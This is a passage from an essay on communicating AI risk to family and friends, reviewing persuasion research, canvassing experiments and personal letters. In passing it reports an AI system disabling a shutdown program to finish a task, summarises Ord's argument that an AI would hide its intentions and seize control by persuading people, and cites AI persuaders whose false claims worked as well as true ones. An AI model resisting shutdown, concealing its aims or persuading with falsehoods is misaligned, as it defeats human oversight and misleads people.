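Reading about the risks also made people slightly less inclined to believe that science can solve almost any problem. That could be awkward for a speaker who then says that researchers might solve alignment in time.

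These effects may be overestimated or underestimated, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but had no such rule for the comparison group, which had no article to read. The rule therefore removed impatient people from the two article groups but not from the comparison group.

In an earlier American experiment, one group read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". In that group 55% supported the development of AI, compared with 58% of people who read no message. This doesn't establish that a warning works better with more detail, because the two experiments differed in subject as well as length and used different questions. They show that a detailed article about everyday risks can change opinions, but not that it does so better than an equally detailed article about extinction.

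### The opening that nobody has tested

No experiment covered here compared a short account of how developers train AI with a plain warning of the same length. The closest work comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends a combination of explanations, metaphors, issues and values, which the institute tested in survey experiments, focus groups, and interviews held before and after people encountered them.

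According to FrameWorks Institute's *METHODS SUPPLEMENT Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the institute's first phase of research showed that the public did not have a good grasp of what AI is or how it works. Before starting its experiments, the institute therefore surveyed 250 people about how they define AI, to find an accurate definition that everyone in the experiments could use. The experiment on everyday risks also began by defining AI. Researchers who want to compare openings find that they need to supply some shared understanding first, even if only in a sentence, but a speaker who opens with jobs or extinction at a family dinner usually leaves it out.

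Dialogue is even harder to test in this way, because readers can't reply to an article and its author can't learn from them. A researcher could still compare a live conversation with a text that makes the same points, then ask people in both groups to explain the argument.

Such a test would have to measure something other than willingness to act. If Trippenbach's group had added "Developers train AI systems and do not write their behaviour line by line" as a nineteenth message, it would probably have come last, because it gives people little reason to sign a petition. But it was one of the first things the woman's brother needed to hear.

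## Do conversations with family and friends spread accurate understanding?

The woman's brother now knows that nobody wrote out an AI system's behaviour line by line. He may tell a colleague at lunch, and she may tell her husband. A dinner conversation could reach people who would never read an essay about AI risk, though they may hear something slightly different from what the woman said.

The idea that opinions spread like this comes from research on the 1940 American presidential election. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly between May and November, expecting newspapers and radio to change their votes. Few voters switched, and they mentioned conversations as an influence more often than newspapers or broadcasts. Lazarsfeld's group suggested that political ideas reach many people in two steps. A minority who follow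 the news closely pick up ideas from the media and pass them to people they know. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed this "two-step flow" in their 1955 book *Personal Influence*.

The early evidence for the two-step flow hypothesis, that ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders and from them to other people, was thin. Elihu Katz, who helped develop the hypothesis, pointed out in 1957 that the original researchers in Ohio had interviewed a scattered sample of voters, so they could not follow an opinion from one person to the next. They also relied on people's own reports of who gave political advice to whom.

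Mistakes can spread in the same two steps, and an argument is easier to get wrong than a recommendation. A voter who asks a neighbour whom to support only has to remember a name, but the argument for AI risk has six steps. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of being passed on correctly in each retelling, independently of the others. If the brother knows all six, his colleague has about a 53% chance of hearing them all correctly, and her husband about 28%.

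People also tend to replace what they find strange with something familiar. In his 1932 book *Remembering*, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described how English students retold a Native American story about ghosts. They changed canoes to boats and often left out the ghosts. Someone who hears that an AI system disabled a shutdown program to finish some maths problems could easily retell it as a story about an AI that is afraid to die.

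In a 2015 study by Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues, people passed information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial chemical along chains of ten. The account became shorter and less accurate with retelling. People's sense of how dangerous the chemical was changed less, because they adjusted the account to fit what they already believed. If talk about AI works similarly, people who hear about its risks through others will end up about as worried as those who told them, but will know less about why.

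### Talking about the climate at home

The closest study of everyday conversation about a large danger concerns climate change. *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science* (Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,263 American adults in early 2015 and 72% of them again about seven months later. It asked how often they discussed global warming with family and friends, from "never" to "often", and what percentage of climate scientists they thought had concluded that human-caused global warming is happening. The second question has a fairly well-established answer, so it measures knowledge, which the studies of AI arguments mostly did not do.

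People who reported talking more about climate change in the first survey gave higher estimates of agreement among climate scientists in the second, even after the researchers controlled for their first estimates. Since most climate scientists do agree, a higher estimate was usually more accurate. People who gave higher estimates in the first survey also talked more later. Goldberg and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which people learn about the agreement through conversation and then have more reason to talk.

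The effect was small. People who reported one standard deviation more discussion in the first survey gave answers 0.08 standard deviations higher in the second. If the standard deviation of those answers was 25 percentage points (a guess for illustration), the difference would be 2 percentage points.

The conversations also may not have caused it. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to discuss the climate. Someone who follows the news closely in March is likely to talk about global warming then, and may have read more about what scientists think by October. The researchers also didn't ask what people said, so a man who tells his family every week that global warming is a hoax would count as discussing it often.

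People whose discussion of global warming increased between the surveys became more worried, but the increase did not directly make them more likely to believe that it is happening or that people cause it. Those beliefs rose only indirectly, through perceived scientific agreement. People who talked more gave higher estimates of the percentage of scientists who agree, and people who gave higher estimates were more likely to believe. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that the content of the discussion matters. Talking about a danger can apparently raise concern by itself, but understanding depends on someone in the conversation having a correct fact to pass on.

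"Nearly all climate scientists agree" is short, easy to repeat and settles a good deal for a listener who trusts scientists. AI has no equivalent, because specialists disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. When AI Impacts told people that experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, many lowered their own estimates. The closest substitute is probably a fact that almost all specialists accept, such as that developers train these systems rather than write their rules. The brother could repeat that accurately at lunch, but his colleague couldn't tell from it whether to worry.

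Researchers could cheaply repeat the climate study with questions about AI. They would ask people how often they discuss AI at home, then ask them six months later what a chatbot does when someone types a question. If the people who talked most still answered that it looks up a response in a database, conversation would not be improving understanding much.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep

To find out whether a conversation changes people, researchers have to randomly assign who has one. Political scientists have done this on other subjects, using trained canvassers who knock on strangers' doors.

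Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, studied conversations in Miami about prejudice against transgender people. The question needed a new test because a widely reported paper by other researchers, about the same organisation's canvassing for gay marriage, had been retracted. The 56 canvassers asked voters for their views, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, and invited them to talk about a time when someone had judged them for being different. A comparison group talked about recycling. Of the 501 people who came to the door, those who had the ten-minute conversation about prejudice felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those in the comparison group. The difference lasted at least three months.

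In the first two follow-up surveys, the conversation seemed to have made no difference to support for a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", which the canvassers had explained to the others, so they added a definition to the third survey. In that survey, the group that had talked about prejudice supported the law more than the recycling group did, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Without the definition, the two groups had in effect been answering different questions. A survey that asks about "AI agents" or "alignment" without defining them could likewise miss a real change of opinion or show a false one.

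The researchers also showed people a television advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained, and the advertisement's effect had worn off by the last survey. The statistical evidence for this part of the study is weaker, but the result is still encouraging for a sister whose brother will look up Yann LeCun's opposing arguments after they talk.

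*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments on what made the conversations work. In the first, canvassers in Tennessee and California talked to voters about immigrants who lack legal status. Some voters heard the usual arguments and corrections of common misconceptions. Others heard these and also exchanged stories with the canvasser, who talked about an immigrant they knew and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. The canvassers did not criticise anything the voter said. A third group talked briefly about something else.

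The arguments and corrections alone had no detectable effect. With the stories, voters became more favourable to immigrants and stayed so for at least four months. They strongly supported 33% of the pro-immigrant policies, compared with 29% in the group that discussed something else. The overall effect was 0.08 standard deviations, which means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one assigned to the full conversation would be more favourable about 52% of the time. The effect was about 50% larger among people who actually got into the conversation. The version with stories also took 11 minutes instead of 5, though longer conversations did no better in the second experiment.

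Roni Porat and colleagues' *Listen for a change?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which 1,485 Americans each had a video conversation of about ten minutes on the same subject. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed people's views on policy, and these effects were still present five weeks later. Listening well did not make the story more persuasive, although many people who give advice on difficult conversations would say it does. It did make people think better of the canvasser and consider what they heard more carefully.

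This is evidence against listening as a persuasion technique, but much weaker evidence against the advice to listen first. The canvassers had prepared their story before the call, so they could use little of what they heard. A sister who listens to find out what her brother doesn't understand can change what she says next. If he thinks better of her afterwards, she may also get another conversation, which a canvasser doesn't need.

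### From prejudice to AI risk

The canvassers were asking people to feel more warmly towards other people, so a moving story about an immigrant succeeded if it left the listener sympathetic. If the woman at dinner tells her family a moving story about lying awake over AI, they will sympathise with her but may still think she is mistaken about AI.

Stories may carry over better if they are about how the danger works. The father who ran maintenance at a chemical works remembered a manager who had a safety valve wired shut because production was behind. He already believed that story, and it includes the step about competition that many listeners lack. But people can also learn something false from a story, as the Facebook draft with the monkey's paw showed. None of the canvassing experiments would have detected this, because the researchers measured attitudes, not whether voters could explain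 immigration law.

It's also unclear whether arguments would fail as badly for AI as they did for immigration. Many Americans have argued about immigration for years and have party loyalties. Fewer people have a settled opinion on whether an AI system would resist shutdown, so they may be more open to a plain explanation. The newcomers at Harvard changed their estimates most, which fits this guess, but they had chosen to come.

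### How far a persuasive person gets

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of how much one good conversation can persuade someone. To test whether AI systems persuade better than people, the researchers recruited several kinds of human persuader and offered most of them prizes of up to £1,000. Nearly 7,000 people took part as listeners. In the experiments on opinions, listeners rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

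| Who did the persuading | Average shift, compared with an unpolitical chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 14 points |

The top half of this table can reassure people who worry that they aren't eloquent enough. World-class debaters with eight hours of preparation shifted people's views less than four points further than unprepared members of the public did.

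The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the listeners for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The shift produced by people had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero, and the shift produced by AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The Existential Risk Observatory's assumption that about half of an effect tends to last looks optimistic beside these figures, at least for a single conversation about policy.

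In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied mostly on stories, the listener's values, or questions and listening. These conversations were about as persuasive as the fact-heavy ones, which seems to contradict the canvassing experiments. But the persuaders chose their own methods, so those who told stories may have differed in other ways, and typed stories may be less persuasive than spoken ones.

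The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. More worryingly, false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Listeners' sense that someone had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate, and false claims were as likely as true ones to go with a feeling of having learned a lot.

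So if the aunt says she has learned a great deal and that her niece has convinced her, this is no evidence that what she learned is correct. The niece has to check the explanation separately, preferably before her aunt repeats it to others.

All of these persuaders were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may respond differently to someone they already know and trust, and that messages between friends can be unusually effective. A relative can also raise the subject again next month, which could make up for the fading or could annoy the family.

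### Two letters home

George Rosenfeld, who works at Coefficient Giving, an organisation that funds work on AI risk, found it hard to bring up the subject with his family. When he went home for Passover in spring 2026, he no longer felt able to have ordinary conversations with people he loved without mentioning how much he thought might change. So he wrote them a letter, which his employer later published as *A personal letter on transformative AI*. In it, he tells them that it feels "strange, and lonely" to hold these views and not share them.

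He takes account of what his readers know. He begins with the chatbot that plans their holidays, admits his views are unusual and says he doubted them himself for a long time. He briefly explains how companies train AI systems. He thinks people will more likely than not avoid the worst outcomes, a much milder view than readers might expect from someone in his job.

The letter runs to well over two thousand words, with about thirty footnotes, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is why a system with a harmless goal might resist shutdown. Rosenfeld covers training, competition and the speed of progress. He calls an AI takeover the "most sci-fi risk of all" and says it needs a deeper explanation, but he only links to one. His relatives could finish the letter knowing that he fears AI systems might escape human control, but without being able to explain why the systems would try.

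Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news company Axios, had written a much blunter note to his wife and three children that January. In *Jim VandeHei's note to his kids* (VandeHei, 2026), he says he is certain that AI will upend their work and lives within "months, not years", and adds that he isn't trying to frighten them. Rosenfeld tells his family that he might one day cringe at how wrong he was. That leaves him more room than VandeHei to change his mind without losing their trust, because a family will remember the deadline in a confident prediction.

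Unlike a conversation, a letter can be forwarded to a friend with its wording and footnotes intact, but the writer can't see how the reader reacts. Neither Rosenfeld nor VandeHei published his family's replies, so we don't know whether the letters led to understanding, worry or just a polite response. People outside the family did respond to Rosenfeld. One offered to bet up to $10,000 against the rapid progress he expects, and another, who had recently "ruined Greek Easter", said they could relate.

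### Handing over a chapter

People who don't trust their own explanation of AI risk can share someone else's. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a LessWrong post, reprints thirteen pages of *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. The post argues that a first explanation can go wrong in many ways, because leaving out a single piece can change what follows from the rest. It recommends printing the pages, since screens distract people.

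Ord includes the step that Rosenfeld leaves to a link, and his account of resistance to shutdown doesn't depend on fear or an urge to survive. He explains that an AI system wouldn't need robots to take control, because the most destructive rulers in history got their way by persuading other people. He also answers the objection that an AI clever enough to take over would realise that people didn't want it to. He says it would realise this and hide its intentions for that reason.

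Sceptical parents would be a good test of the chapter because they have no need to be polite. A commenter on the post called the chapter the best explanation they had seen, but that commenter already knew how AI safety advocates struggle to simplify the case. Such a reader would find it harder to judge how much the chapter would help someone new to the idea.

The chapter is also dated. Ord's main examples are systems that play chess, Go and old video games, while a parent in 2026 is more likely to be thinking about ChatGPT. He wrote that people on both sides expected human-level AI to be decades away, and that those who urged caution typically wanted research, not regulation. If a daughter gives her father this chapter and then tells him that companies may build human-level AI within ten years and that she wants a law, he will notice the mismatch. She could tell him beforehand which parts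 are out of date, but then she is explaining the subject herself again.

### When the speaker becomes the problem

One man who often speaks in public about AI risk says that when friends ask what he has been working on and he answers honestly, they tend to become kinder as his account gets darker. This irritates him, and he feels bad about that because they are only being kind. But he senses that they are trying to help with his state of mind and don't believe there is any other problem to solve.

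He has tried three ways out and isn't happy with any of them. Changing the subject is pleasant but wastes the opportunity. When he talks about what governments might do, his friend asks about China, Donald Trump and market forces. These are fair questions, but a friend who doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to help answer them, and can easily conclude that the whole thing is hopeless or silly. Saying openly that they are talking about two different problems has soured the conversation at least once.

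In Stalnaker's terms, the two friends have added to their common ground that one of them is worried, but not that the worry is about something real. Rosenfeld's letter runs the same risk because he starts with his own loneliness and fear, and a caring family might reply to that first.

The man sees his friends' side fairly. He imagines a religious acquaintance who fears that a sibling will go to hell and asks for advice, and he admits that he would find it very hard not to sound condescending. Someone replied that people who warn about AI look like evangelists from the outside, because they describe an unseen power and a coming catastrophe and say everyone must convert. Friends are usually patient with an evangelist at first, but become less patient if he persists. The person who replied recommended sharing the feelings behind the worry instead of pressing the logic. That might be kinder,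 but it would probably bring on more of the sympathy that started the trouble.

Others suggested that people who deny the risk must have some emotional reason, since the basic case is so obvious. One reply described an open-minded philosophy professor who had listened and raised many doubts. Some were about whether morality is objective, and the two never settled these. The person who had talked to him later realised they could have left morality out, because an AI system might be dangerous whether or not moral truths exist. The professor had also spent a career listening to people trying to convince him of strange things. He took the worry somewhat seriously but did not change his life over it, which seems reasonable after a conversation or two.

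A speaker could avoid some of this by saying what she wants from the conversation. "I'm all right, but I'd like to know whether you think I'm wrong" invites a friend to discuss AI rather than console her. She also has to accept that he may not want to, and that people who heard about the end of the world at Passover may not want to discuss it again at the next holiday. Rosenfeld writes that after several years he still gets waves of stress and disbelief. A relative who fully takes in the argument for the first time may feel something similar, with less practice at handling it and perhaps alone on the drive home. Calling a few days later would be considerate, and it would also show what the relative remembers.

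### Training people whom others trust

Most families don't include anyone who works on AI risk. A communications specialist with more than ten years' experience of climate work has proposed a way to reach them by deliberately organising the second step of the two-step flow. The proposal is modelled on Climate Outreach, a British charity that studies how different people think about climate change and trains others to talk to them. The charity surveyed 10,385 people and divided the public into seven groups by their values, such as how much they care about security or tradition. It shares the results for free, and bodies from local councils to the UN's climate panel have used its work.

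An equivalent for AI would survey the same seven groups about AI, find out whom each group trusts, test messages and then train the trusted people. These might be doctors, scientists, religious leaders or members of other professions, and they would talk to sceptical adults who aren't looking for information about AI. The specialist found no organisation that does all of this. To save money, the project could build on a 2024 survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, which asked 3,513 UK residents about particular uses of AI.

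The proposal's author acknowledges its weaknesses, including their own inexperience in AI safety and the modest effects they expect. People who responded doubted that public engagement is what AI safety most lacks, and suggested that policy specialists and professional bodies might be a better first audience. The proposal also relies on the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which could only rank messages about extinction relative to the other messages tested.

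People may not need to resemble their listeners to persuade them. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* reports eight experiments in which sharing these characteristics with listeners gave persuaders no reliable advantage. The researchers find this encouraging because it suggests that voters can persuade each other despite their differences.

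However, trusting someone on one subject doesn't automatically mean trusting them on another. Katz and Lazarsfeld found that the women in Decatur, Illinois, whom others consulted about fashion were mostly not the ones consulted about public affairs. A family doctor's patients believe her about their blood pressure, but they may wonder why she is talking about AI, and she may not be able to answer their follow-up questions. She would be most convincing on points related to her own work, such as whether doctors still check a computer's recommendations when the waiting room is full.

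She would also repeat any mistake in her training to hundreds of people, with the authority of her profession. If the trainers tell her that AI systems take every request literally, her patients will believe that too. So the trainers would have to check what she understood. Clinicians usually check a patient's understanding by asking the patient to explain the advice in their own words. The trainers could go further and have her explain the argument to someone who has never heard it, then ask that person what she said.
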